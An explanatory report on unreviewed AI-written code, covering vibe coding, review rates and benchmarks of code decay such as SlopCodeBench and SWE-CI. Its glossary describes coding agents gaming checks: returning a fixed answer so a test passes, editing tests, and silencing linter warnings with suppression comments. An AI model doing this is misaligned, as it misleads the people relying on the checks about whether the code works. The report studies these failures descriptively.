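# Uncontrolled vibe coding: how unreviewed AI-written code declines, and how coding agents game tests and lint rules

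## What is uncontrolled vibe coding?

Vibe coding means describing a desired program to an AI system in plain language and accepting the resulting code without reading it. It is uncontrolled when no person reviews changes before they enter the codebase, the program's full source code. This worries engineers because code that AI systems keep extending without review can grow more complex and repetitive with each change, and because the systems sometimes pass automated checks without meeting the requirements those checks are meant to test.

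### How the term widened

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI and once led AI at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) dates the post to 2 February 2025 and reports about 4.5 million views. Karpathy described dictating requests to a coding tool and pressing "Accept All" on every edit. "I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote. A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes. He pasted error messages back without comment, and when the model could not fix a bug, he asked for random changes until the bug went away. The code grew beyond his usual comprehension, which he thought was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects."

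Within weeks, people were using the term for any code written with AI help. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* and strictly defined vibe coding as building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. Under his definition, a developer who has read the code, tested it and can explain it to somebody else is doing ordinary software development, even if a model wrote the code.

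The looser usage spread anyway. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) described vibe coding as generating entire applications from prompts, without specifying whether anyone reads the code. IBM's *What is agentic engineering?* (Gutowska, 2026) describes it as prompting AI tools for code instead of writing it by hand. By February 2026, the engineer Addy Osmani was calling it a "suitcase term" that covered both weekend hacks and disciplined work under human oversight (*Agentic Engineering*, 2026). Karpathy has since suggested "agentic engineering" as a name for the supervised kind.

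Survey figures for vibe coding depend on how the question defines it. Nearly 72% of Stack Overflow's respondents in 2025 said that vibe coding was not part of their professional work. Half a year later, Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) found that 48% of its respondents had used AI for "vibe coding / creating new projects with mostly AI-generated code". The two figures do not show a trend, because Sonar surveyed only developers who already used AI at work, and its wording would include someone who read every line. From here on, this report uses "vibe coding" in Willison's strict sense.

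### One change, from request to merge

Most vibe coding is now done with a coding agent, which is a language model running in a loop that reads files, edits them, runs commands and reacts to the output. For example, the owner of an online shop might want to let customers enter a discount code at checkout.

1. The owner types the request. A person has the most influence at this point, because the request fixes what the agent will build and what will count as finished.
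2. The agent searches the codebase, reads the files that handle checkout and may propose a plan, which the owner can correct or reject.
3. The agent edits the files. The owner can read each diff as it appears, or accept everything.
4. The agent runs the tests, which are small programs that call the shop's code and compare the answer with an expected one. If a test fails, the agent reads the error, edits again and reruns the tests. The owner can interrupt. Unless somebody has locked the test files, the agent can also edit the tests.
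5. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other people can inspect and comment on before it enters the shared codebase.
6. Continuous integration (CI) starts. A server automatically builds the program with the proposed change and runs the tests and other checks on it. A person can read the results, and can also ask whether the checks cover the new behaviour at all.
7. Somebody approves the pull request and merges it. The discount code is now part of the shop, and the next change will build on it.

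Auto-merge replaces the last step, human approval, with a rule that merges the pull request as soon as the checks pass, so nobody has to open it any more. The checks detect only the faults that somebody wrote a check for. Often the agent has also written the new tests, so if it misread the request, the same mistake can end up in both the code and its test.

The agent decides most of the details even when a person is at the keyboard. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and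 what code to write. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic used a language model to classify the decisions. The analysis also left out non-interactive use, which people presumably supervise least.

Approving an agent's commands is different from reading its code. Many agents ask permission before they run a command, since a command can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscription plans have by default sent each action to an automated classifier instead of to the user. These figures don't measure whether anyone reads the code, because a developer can skip every prompt and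 still review the finished pull request line by line, or approve a hundred prompts without ever looking at a diff.

### Levels of supervision

People use "AI-written" to describe code produced in several ways, from a developer reviewing every suggested line to an agent merging its own work overnight.

| Arrangement | What a person looks at | What can stop a bad change |
|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line acceptance | Each suggestion as it appears | The developer, at every line |
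| Supervised session | The plan and the finished diff | The developer, then CI |
| Independently reviewed pull request | The whole change, read by someone who did not prompt for it | The reviewer and CI |
| Pull request with AI review only | At most the AI reviewer's comments | A second model, CI, and whoever presses merge |
| Vibe coding by hand | The running program | The user, if the fault is visible on screen |
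| Unattended agent with auto-merge | Nothing before the merge | CI alone |

The last two rows count as uncontrolled here, and so does AI-only review if whoever merges the change has not read it. A finding about one row does not carry over to another. For example, if an agent extends its own code for weeks without anyone reading it and the code decays, that is evidence about the bottom of the table, but it does not show that a team with careful reviewers would see the same decay. Good results from such a team also do not justify turning on auto-merge.

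Having a second AI review the code does not make up for a lack of human review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans. Contributors abandoned 34.9% of the first group and 21.6% of the second. Some of the gap may come from selection, since maintainers may have left the changes they cared least about to AI reviewers. Merge rates also measure acceptance, which is a weak proxy for code quality.

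Individual developers also drift between rows. In May 2026, Willison (2026) admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* that he no longer reviews every line that agents write, even for production software. He had started treating an agent like another team in a large company, whose code he wouldn't read unless something broke. The comparison made him uneasy because an agent, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose. He also recognized that each unread change that turns out fine makes him more likely to trust the agent when he shouldn't.

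### Terms for what goes wrong

If merging the discount code stops gift cards from working at checkout, the merge has caused a *regression*, which means that a change has broken something that worked before. Even if everything works, the agent may have pasted the same discount calculation into the basket page, the checkout page and the invoice. This repetition is a *code smell*, a pattern that works but makes code harder to understand or change. It also creates *technical debt*, the extra work that a shortcut causes later. When the shop changes its discount rules, somebody must find and edit all three copies. If they miss one, the invoice could show a different discount from the checkout.

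*Static analysis* checks source code for faults without running it. A static-analysis tool could detect that the text a customer types into the discount box goes straight into a database query, which is a well-known security hole. A *linter* is a static-analysis tool that checks code against a list of style and error rules. It might flag a variable that the agent created and never used. Developers can silence a finding with a *suppression comment*, a note in the code that makes the tool ignore that place. This is legitimate when the finding is a false alarm, but an agent can also use it to quickly silence a warning without fixing the fault.

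*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a check without achieving its purpose. If the only test requires an order of 100 with the code SPRING to cost 90, an agent could write a function that returns 90 for every order. The test would pass, but the shop would lose money. The usual way to detect this is with *held-out tests*, which the agent never sees. The function would fail a held-out test with an order of 200.

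Complexity has a measure of its own. *Cyclomatic complexity* is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly its decision points plus one. An honest version of the discount function, which takes 10% off orders of 50 or more, fits in five lines of Python:

```python
def final_price(total, code):
    if code == "SPRING":
        if total >= 50:
            return total * 0.9
    return total
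```

The two `if` lines are the decision points, so the complexity is 2 + 1 = 3. The three paths are a wrong code, a right code on an order that is too small, and a right code on a large enough order. The formal definition gives the same answer. It uses a graph of the function, with a node for each `if`, each `return` and the exit, and an arrow for each possible step between them. Complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of nodes plus two, which here is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3.

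Each path needs at least one test, and the one test with an order of 100 covers only the last path. A function with a complexity of 30 needs at least 30 tests, and anyone who edits it has to keep that many cases in mind. The count is rough because tools calculate it differently. If a programmer joins the two conditions with `and` on one line, some tools still report 3 and others report 2. The function that passes the test by always returning 90 has a complexity of 1, so a low number doesn't mean that the logic is right.

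### How common is it?

Coding agents are now ordinary tools. JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey by the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, found in April that 59% of 1,100 respondents used agents at work, up from 31% a year before. Its sample included students, academics and executives, which probably explains part of the difference from JetBrains' results.

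It is less clear what share of code is written by agents. Developers in Sonar's survey put the AI-generated or AI-assisted share at 42%, according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) found that most teams used AI for a quarter of their code or less. Both figures are self-estimates, and "AI-assisted" can mean that AI completed a single line.

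The evidence that people don't read AI-written code is thinner than the evidence that AI wrote it. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and team leads, summarised by Inc. Russia, 82% said that staff still check most or all AI code by hand. The same survey suggests that this checking can be shallow, as 58% reported understanding only the general intent of the code and 11% mainly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Sonar found that only 48% always check AI output before committing it, but Sonar sells code-checking tools and has an interest in that number.

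Public records on GitHub, the largest host of shared code, show what people did rather than what they report. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Another 23% had been reviewed only by AI systems, which leaves about 16% with any human reviewer. In repositories where the dataset held both agent and human pull requests, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests had no review, against 34.5% of the humans', and a person had taken part in reviewing about three in ten of either kind. The 61.4% figure therefore depends a good deal on which projects agents work in, and it does not show that the same maintainers review agents' pull requests less often than people's.

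*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests over time. The share of agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, which is about the steady rate for human-written ones. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they count as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues consider both classifications defensible.

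GitHub records also don't show all the reading developers do, such as going through the diff in an editor before opening the pull request, and they don't show whether an approval was careful or automatic. The person Karpathy described, who builds alone and accepts everything, may never open a pull request.

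## Does code get worse when agents keep extending their own work?

In experiments, it usually does. Researchers imitate someone who builds alone and accepts everything by giving a coding agent a series of requests, letting it extend its own code without intervening, and measuring the result after each request. Three benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) from 2026 take roughly this approach. In the one that measures code structure directly, complexity became more concentrated in 77% of runs, and the code became more repetitive in almost as many. In the other two, agents kept adding features but often broke older ones. It is less clear how much the messy structure itself matters, because it hardly predicted whether an agent's next change would work.

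### Why a single task cannot show decline

Most coding benchmarks give the agent one complete request, test the answer and throw the code away. Nobody has to extend the code, so a bad design has no consequences.

In the online shop, for example, an agent can write the discount code SPRING directly into the price function, or it can keep a list of codes and their rules in one place. Both versions pass a test for SPRING. Then the owner asks for a second code, for codes that expire and for codes that only returning customers can use. The list mostly needs new entries, while the function needs another branch each time. After a dozen requests, the version with the list is much easier to change, but a benchmark that stops after the first request gives both versions the same score. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-CI* that a brittle bug fix and a well-designed one can pass the same tests,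 and that only later changes expose the difference.

To reveal decline, a benchmark has to hold back later requirements and make the agent build on its own code. A single larger task lets the agent read every requirement before it chooses a design. Starting each task in a series from a fresh copy of human-written code erases any damage the agent did earlier.

### A test made of successive changes

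*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output in bulk.) The agent starts the first checkpoint with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint it receives new requirements and the code it has written so far, but no record of the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its own past decisions from the code.

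One of the problems is a tool that searches source code:

1. The tool finds exact text and simple text patterns in Python files.
2. It also has to search JavaScript and C++ files.
3. It has to match the structure of code, and not only its text.
4. It gains more precise selection rules and can automatically fix what it finds.
5. It has to support Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth, while one that separates the language-specific parts from the start only has to add to them. The instructions specify what the program must accept and output, but leave its internal structure to the agent.

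Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models on the Python version of the benchmark, using coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The standard prompt asked only for a program that fully satisfied the specification, with an up-to-date list of the packages it needed. The agents never saw the tests and got no test results between checkpoints.

The benchmark has three pass rates. A *strict* pass requires every test to succeed, including all tests from earlier checkpoints. An *isolated* pass leaves out the earlier tests. A *core* pass covers only behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example. The best model, GPT 5.5, strictly passed 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). Its isolated rate was 28.1% and its core rate was 66.8%. No model strictly passed every checkpoint of any problem.

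The 14.8% figure is a harsh measure. Agents had to guess edge cases that the specification did not mention, and one wrong guess at the second checkpoint can fail every checkpoint after it. In ordinary use, somebody might notice the fault and ask for a fix. A low strict rate also doesn't show decline, since an agent could do equally badly from beginning to end. The change in the core pass rate is more informative. It fell from 64.6% at the start of problems to 35.5% at the end, which may be because the code got worse or because the later checkpoints are harder. Orlanski and colleagues could have separated these causes by also running the later checkpoints from clean code, but they did not.

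### How to measure tangled and repeated code

Pass rates don't measure how code is structured, so Orlanski and colleagues also measured structure after every checkpoint. Their first measure, structural erosion, is based on the way agents often patch new logic into existing functions instead of writing new ones. Over time, a few functions come to contain most of the program's decisions.

The calculation begins by giving each function a mass, which combines its cyclomatic complexity with its length:

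```
mass    = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10
          ----------------------------------------------
                     mass of all functions
```

The square root reduces the influence of length, so a long but simple function does not outweigh a short, complex one. The cutoff of 10 comes from Radon, a widely used tool for analysing Python code.

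Suppose a program has one large function with a complexity of 25 and 100 lines, plus ten helper functions, each with a complexity of 3 and nine lines. The large function has a mass of 25 × √100 = 250. Each helper has a mass of 3 × √9 = 9, so the ten helpers add up to 90. Only the large function is above the cutoff, so erosion is 250 / (250 + 90), or about 74%.

Suppose somebody then splits the large function into five functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 6. Each has a mass of 6 × √25 = 30, for a total of 150. No function is above the cutoff any more, so erosion falls to 0. The program makes about as many decisions as before and is 25 lines longer, but a developer can now read, test and edit each part separately.

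The example also shows a weakness of the measure. It includes all of a function with a complexity of 11 but none of one with a complexity of 10, so someone could reduce erosion to zero by splitting functions at arbitrary points, without making the program easier to understand.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either copy other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. One such pattern is a variable that the program creates and uses only once. Lines that are both copied and wasteful count once. If a 200-line program has 50 copied lines and 30 wasteful ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is (50 + 30 − 10) / 200 = 35%.

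Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories (a trajectory is one agent's path through one problem), and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of each program's most complex function grew from 27.5 to 69.0. Nearly all of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

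A program that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a problem called forge illustrates both trends. In the first version, the main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used a standard Python library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, Opus had replaced the library with its own loop. The loop had two branches for each of the seven options, one for a value typed after a space and one for a value typed after an equals sign, though one helper function could have handled them all. The main function had grown to 240 lines and a complexity of 92. By the formula above, its mass had risen from about 80 to about 1,425.

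An earlier version of the benchmark, with 20 problems and 93 checkpoints, produced somewhat different figures. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality* reported a best strict rate of 17.2% for that version, with erosion rising in 80% of runs and verbosity in 89.8%. Both also tended to rise in the later version, which had more problems and models, but verbosity rose in a smaller share of runs.

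### Human code also declines, but more slowly

Software engineers knew long before AI that programs tend to get messier as people change them. To find out whether agents are worse, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same two measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
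|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity added per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as code from human projects. Only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the average agent program. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars scored about the same as famous ones, so the gap is not just a result of comparing agents with the best human teams.

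The shares in the last two rows are closer together. Verbosity also rose in 68% of the human projects, so the agents differ there mainly in how fast it rose. Those speeds are hard to compare, because a step for an agent is a whole feature added to a small, new program, while a step for a human project is the gap between two randomly sampled commits, which could cover a few days or several years. No human developers attempted the 36 problems, and people told only to satisfy the current specification might also write code that gets worse as they extend it.

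Some of the human projects probably contain AI-written code too. In the 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024, median erosion rose by 0.014 and median verbosity by 0.002. Orlanski and colleagues think AI assistance may have contributed to this small shift, but their data cannot separate its effect from that of ordinary ageing.

### Do the measures predict trouble?

Erosion and verbosity matter only if they make software harder to change, and *SlopCodeBench* provides only weak evidence that they do. The correlation between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next was −0.018, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that higher erosion always goes with lower pass rates. The correlation stayed weak in all nine versions of the erosion formula that Orlanski and colleagues tried, which used different cutoffs and different weights for length.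 A plain count of the lines of code predicted the pass rate better, with a correlation of −0.212.

Erosion correlated slightly more strongly with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167), but the number of lines was again a much better predictor (0.502). The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. Much of that increase may have come from the agent having more code to read, whether or not it was tidy.

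Tangled code may still be harmful. Eight checkpoints may be too few for the damage to show, and an agent that can reread an entire small program in seconds might cope with a function that a person would struggle to follow. *SlopCodeBench* shows that agents produce concentrated, repetitive code, but not that this code makes them fail.

High scores can also result from deliberate design choices. The transformers library from the AI company Hugging Face has a verbosity of 0.451, above the agents' average, because its maintainers keep a separate implementation for each family of AI models. The scientific library SciPy has an erosion of 0.441, well above the human average.

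Better measures are hard to find. Sebastian, a researcher at the software company Earendil, reviewed the options in *If coding is solved, what now?* (2026) and concluded that checking code for sloppiness often takes human intuition and taste. The industry's most common method is to have an AI model judge the code, which rarely works in Sebastian's experience. Counting branches and copied lines at least gives the same result every time. The general finding also has some support from a measure that Orlanski and colleagues did not design. Chen and colleagues tested 20 models, and code from every one scored worse than the human originals on a standard maintainability index.

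### Asking the agent for cleaner code

The standard prompt in *SlopCodeBench* did not mention quality, which may partly explain why the agents wrote poor code. Orlanski and colleagues tested this with two other prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting, unnecessary safety checks and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt listed many of the same bad habits, and also told the agent to plan before coding, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy it.

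| Model and prompt | Strict pass rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex, standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4, standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4, anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.4, plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
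| GPT 5.5, standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5, anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT 5.5, plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the first checkpoint on, which lowered the averages in the table. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell to 0.21, below the human average of 0.34. In most cases, the code still got worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code was cleaner at the end of problems than at the start. Orlanski and colleagues do not explain why this combination differed.

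The improvement may be smaller than it appears. The anti-slop prompt lists some of the patterns that the verbosity measure counts, such as single-use variables. An agent that follows the list will get a better score even if its code is no easier to extend.

Strict pass rates fell in five of the six comparisons and stayed level in the sixth. GPT 5.5 fell the most, from 29 checkpoints passed to 18 with the anti-slop prompt and 16 with plan-first. GPT 5.4 passed only two or three fewer, which could easily be chance because each model ran only once with each prompt. Core pass rates rose slightly with plan-first. This suggests the agents still built the main features but handled fewer unstated edge cases, perhaps because the advice against extra safety checks led them to leave out some that the hidden tests required.

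Such instructions are somewhat useful to someone who doesn't read the code. They raise the cost of each checkpoint by about 12%, but they give the project a cleaner start, which may delay when the code becomes a problem.

### Features that stop working

Most software work extends an existing program, and its users care more about whether it still works than about how its functions are organised. *SWE-CI* measures whether programs still work as agents extend them. Chen and colleagues took 100 pairs of older and newer versions from 68 real Python projects. An average of 233 days and 71 commits of human work separated the versions in each pair. The agents started from the older version and had to match the behaviour of the newer one.

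Two agents, normally running on the same model, shared the work. An "architect" looked at which of the newer version's tests still failed and wrote up to five requirements. A "programmer" then changed the code to meet them. They repeated this for up to 20 rounds, each time continuing from the code from the previous round.

Chen and colleagues first score each round by how far the agents have come. If the code passes at least as many tests as it did at the start, the score is the share of the gap they have closed:

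```
a = (tests passed now − tests passed at start) / (tests passed by target − tests passed at start)
```

If the code passes fewer tests than it did at the start, the score is the change divided by the number that passed at the start. A score of 1 means the agents have reached the target, and −1 means every test that passed at the start now fails.

EvoScore then combines the rounds into a weighted average:

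```
EvoScore = (γ·a₁ + γ²·a₂ + … + γᴺ·a_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)
```

Here a₁ is the score for the first round, N is the number of rounds, and γ (gamma) sets how much the later rounds count. All rounds count equally when γ = 1, and a larger γ makes later rounds count more, which favours agents whose early work makes later changes easier.

A hypothetical project passes 80 tests at the start and should pass 100 by the end. One agent passes 96 tests after the first round, 90 after the second and 84 after the third, so its scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Another agent goes from 84 to 90 to 96. Both have an EvoScore of 0.5 with γ = 1, but with γ = 2 the declining agent gets 0.37 and the improving agent 0.63.

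Chen and colleagues also measured the share of tasks that an agent finished without breaking a test that had passed before. This zero-regression rate was below 0.25 for most of the 20 models. Only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, exceeded 0.5.

A rate of 0.25 sounds worse than it is, because one broken test in any round is enough to make a task count as a failure. If an agent avoided regressions in 93% of rounds, and rounds were independent, it would complete only about 23% of 20-round tasks without a regression. But someone who merges every change automatically takes on this kind of accumulating risk.

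The setup probably made regressions more common than in everyday use, because Chen and colleagues forbade the programmer agent to run tests. Ordinary coding agents run tests constantly and can fix much of what they break before they finish. Some regressions were probably temporary, because a newly broken test would appear on the architect's list in the next round. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models, so there was no strong trend over time.

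*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that *SlopCodeBench* lacks. Its benchmark, first released as EvoClaw, contains 98 larger pieces of work, called milestones, from seven open-source projects in five programming languages. In one setup, agents started each milestone from the project's correct code. In the other, they worked through the milestones in order and built on their own earlier code.

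Agents scored above 80% when they started from correct code, but at most 38% when they built on their own. The milestones were the same in both cases, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. The gap was widest for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% from correct code and 21.1% from its own. The result also makes it less likely that the decline is specific to Python.

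The agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady pace, but regressions piled up and carried over into later work. Most of the milestones they completed without any fault were early ones that depended on little else.

Software can get a low score here even when most of it still works. For each milestone, Deng and colleagues combine the share of new tests that the agent got to pass with the share of changed test results that were improvements. An average milestone has about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for existing behaviour. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 17 old ones, it has broken less than 0.3% of the existing tests, but its score drops to about 68% because only half of the results it changed are improvements. One mistake in a central part of the program can break hundreds of tests.

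In all three experiments, nobody read the code or corrected the design while the agent worked, so the results apply only to uncontrolled vibe coding. A developer who noticed the repeated branches in forge at the third checkpoint could have asked for a helper function in one sentence. None of the experiments measured how much such requests would help. Records from real projects, such as those that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, include this kind of human correction.

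### Do newer models do better?

Newer models mostly score higher, but their code is not always cleaner. In *SWE-CI*, newer models beat older ones from the same company in every case, and models from 2026 made the largest gains. In *SWE-Milestone*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.3%, up from 25.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro.

The results of Orlanski and colleagues differ by company:

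| Model | Strict pass rate | Average erosion | Average verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Successive OpenAI models wrote cleaner code, while erosion and verbosity rose slightly with each new Claude Opus model. But Claude Opus was the strongest series in *SWE-CI*, where the agents started from well-organised human code. A model can apparently be good at preserving an existing program and still write tangled code when it starts from scratch.

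The models in these tables are several releases old. More recent results come from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It grades whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading rules, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it breaks a "blocker", a rule whose violation would make a maintainer refuse the change. Other solutions earn points for qualities such as readability. The grading also covers the agent's own tests, which must fail on the original, faulty code to show that they detect the fault.

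One task shows how a maintainer can object to code that works. The agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer treated this as a blocker. An ordinary test of the output would have missed it, and so would a vibe coder who judges the program by running it.

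In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led at 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger tasks and stricter rules. Some of the new rules test thoroughness. For example, an agent that fixes a bug in one place should also fix it in a similar place that the request did not mention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*.

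A score of 49.1% means that a maintainer would merge at least 49.1% of the changes, because a mergeable solution can still lose points for style. The actual share could still be well below 100%, and an agent with auto-merge would also add the changes a maintainer would reject to the codebase. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private. This stops models from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the grading.

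Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each FrontierCode task pairs a codebase with a single issue. The agent never has to extend its own earlier change, so the benchmark does not measure decline over time. The newest models clearly make better individual changes than their predecessors, which should slow the decline, but we can't tell from their FrontierCode scores by how much.

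## What happens in real repositories that adopt coding agents?

On average, open-source projects that adopt coding agents end up with more complex code and more static-analysis warnings than similar projects that don't, although the increase doesn't appear under one statistical method. Some of these projects speed up at first but lose the gain within two months. But developers don't replace agents' merged code any sooner than code written by people. In these projects, unlike in *SlopCodeBench*, people could correct or reject what the agents wrote.

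### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. Developers can give Cursor standing instructions in a configuration file, and the study used the date this file first appeared as the adoption date. It excluded repositories with fewer than 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) to avoid toy projects, but most of the rest were still small, with a median of three contributors and 51 stars.

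He et al. used *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much adopters changed with how much other projects changed over the same period. Looking only at adopters before and after would be misleading, because most projects grow and collect warnings anyway. Comparing the two groups at one moment would also be misleading, because adopters may have been different from the start.

For example, suppose a project has 200 warnings before it adopts Cursor and 300 some months later, while a similar project without Cursor goes from 180 to 220. The adopter gained 100 warnings and the other project gained 40, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 60 warnings. The projects can start from different numbers, but the method assumes that the adopter would also have gained about 40 warnings without Cursor. Researchers can't observe that directly. They can only check whether the two groups followed parallel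 trends before adoption, and in this study they did.

The comparison group had 1,380 repositories that never adopted Cursor. To choose them, He and colleagues estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor, based on its age and recent activity, such as new issues and pull requests. They then matched each adopter with up to three non-adopters that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language.

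Their main method fits a statistical model to the months in which projects were not using Cursor. It uses this model to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, and subtracts the prediction from what actually happened. The calculation uses logarithms, so the result has to be converted into a percentage:

```
effect   = average of (log of actual value − log of predicted value)
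% change = 100 × (e^effect − 1)

For complexity: 100 × (e^0.3481 − 1) ≈ 42%
```

After adoption, static-analysis warnings were 30% higher on average than the model predicted, and complexity was 42% higher. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, which was not statistically significant, so it could easily be chance. He and colleagues measured complexity as the total *cognitive complexity* of the whole codebase. Like cyclomatic complexity, this measure counts decision points, but it gives extra weight to nested ones.

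Projects sped up sharply after adoption, but the gain faded within two months. In the first month, they added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month, they made 14.5% more commits than expected, and after that there was no significant gain. Warnings and complexity stayed high throughout the six months the study tracked after adoption.

Many of the new warnings were about untidy code. In a sample of 195,010 warnings, the average project received about 12 new warnings a month about naming conventions before adoption and 33 after it. Warnings about logic errors rose only from 7.6 to 9.7 a month, and those about security problems from 1.8 to 3.8. This sample had no comparison group, so some of the increase might have happened even without Cursor.

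### The result depends on the statistical method

He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other common versions of difference-in-differences. All three found that projects added more lines, but they disagreed about quality:

| Outcome | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | +17.8% | −0.7% (not significant) |
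| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Duplicated share of lines | +7.0% (not significant) | +1.6% (not significant) | −0.3% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (not significant) |

Two-way fixed effects, an older method, can give biased results when projects adopt a tool at different times, because it partly compares new adopters with earlier ones. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method avoids this by estimating the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averaging the estimates. Many of those monthly groups had fewer than 100 projects, which makes the estimates noisy.

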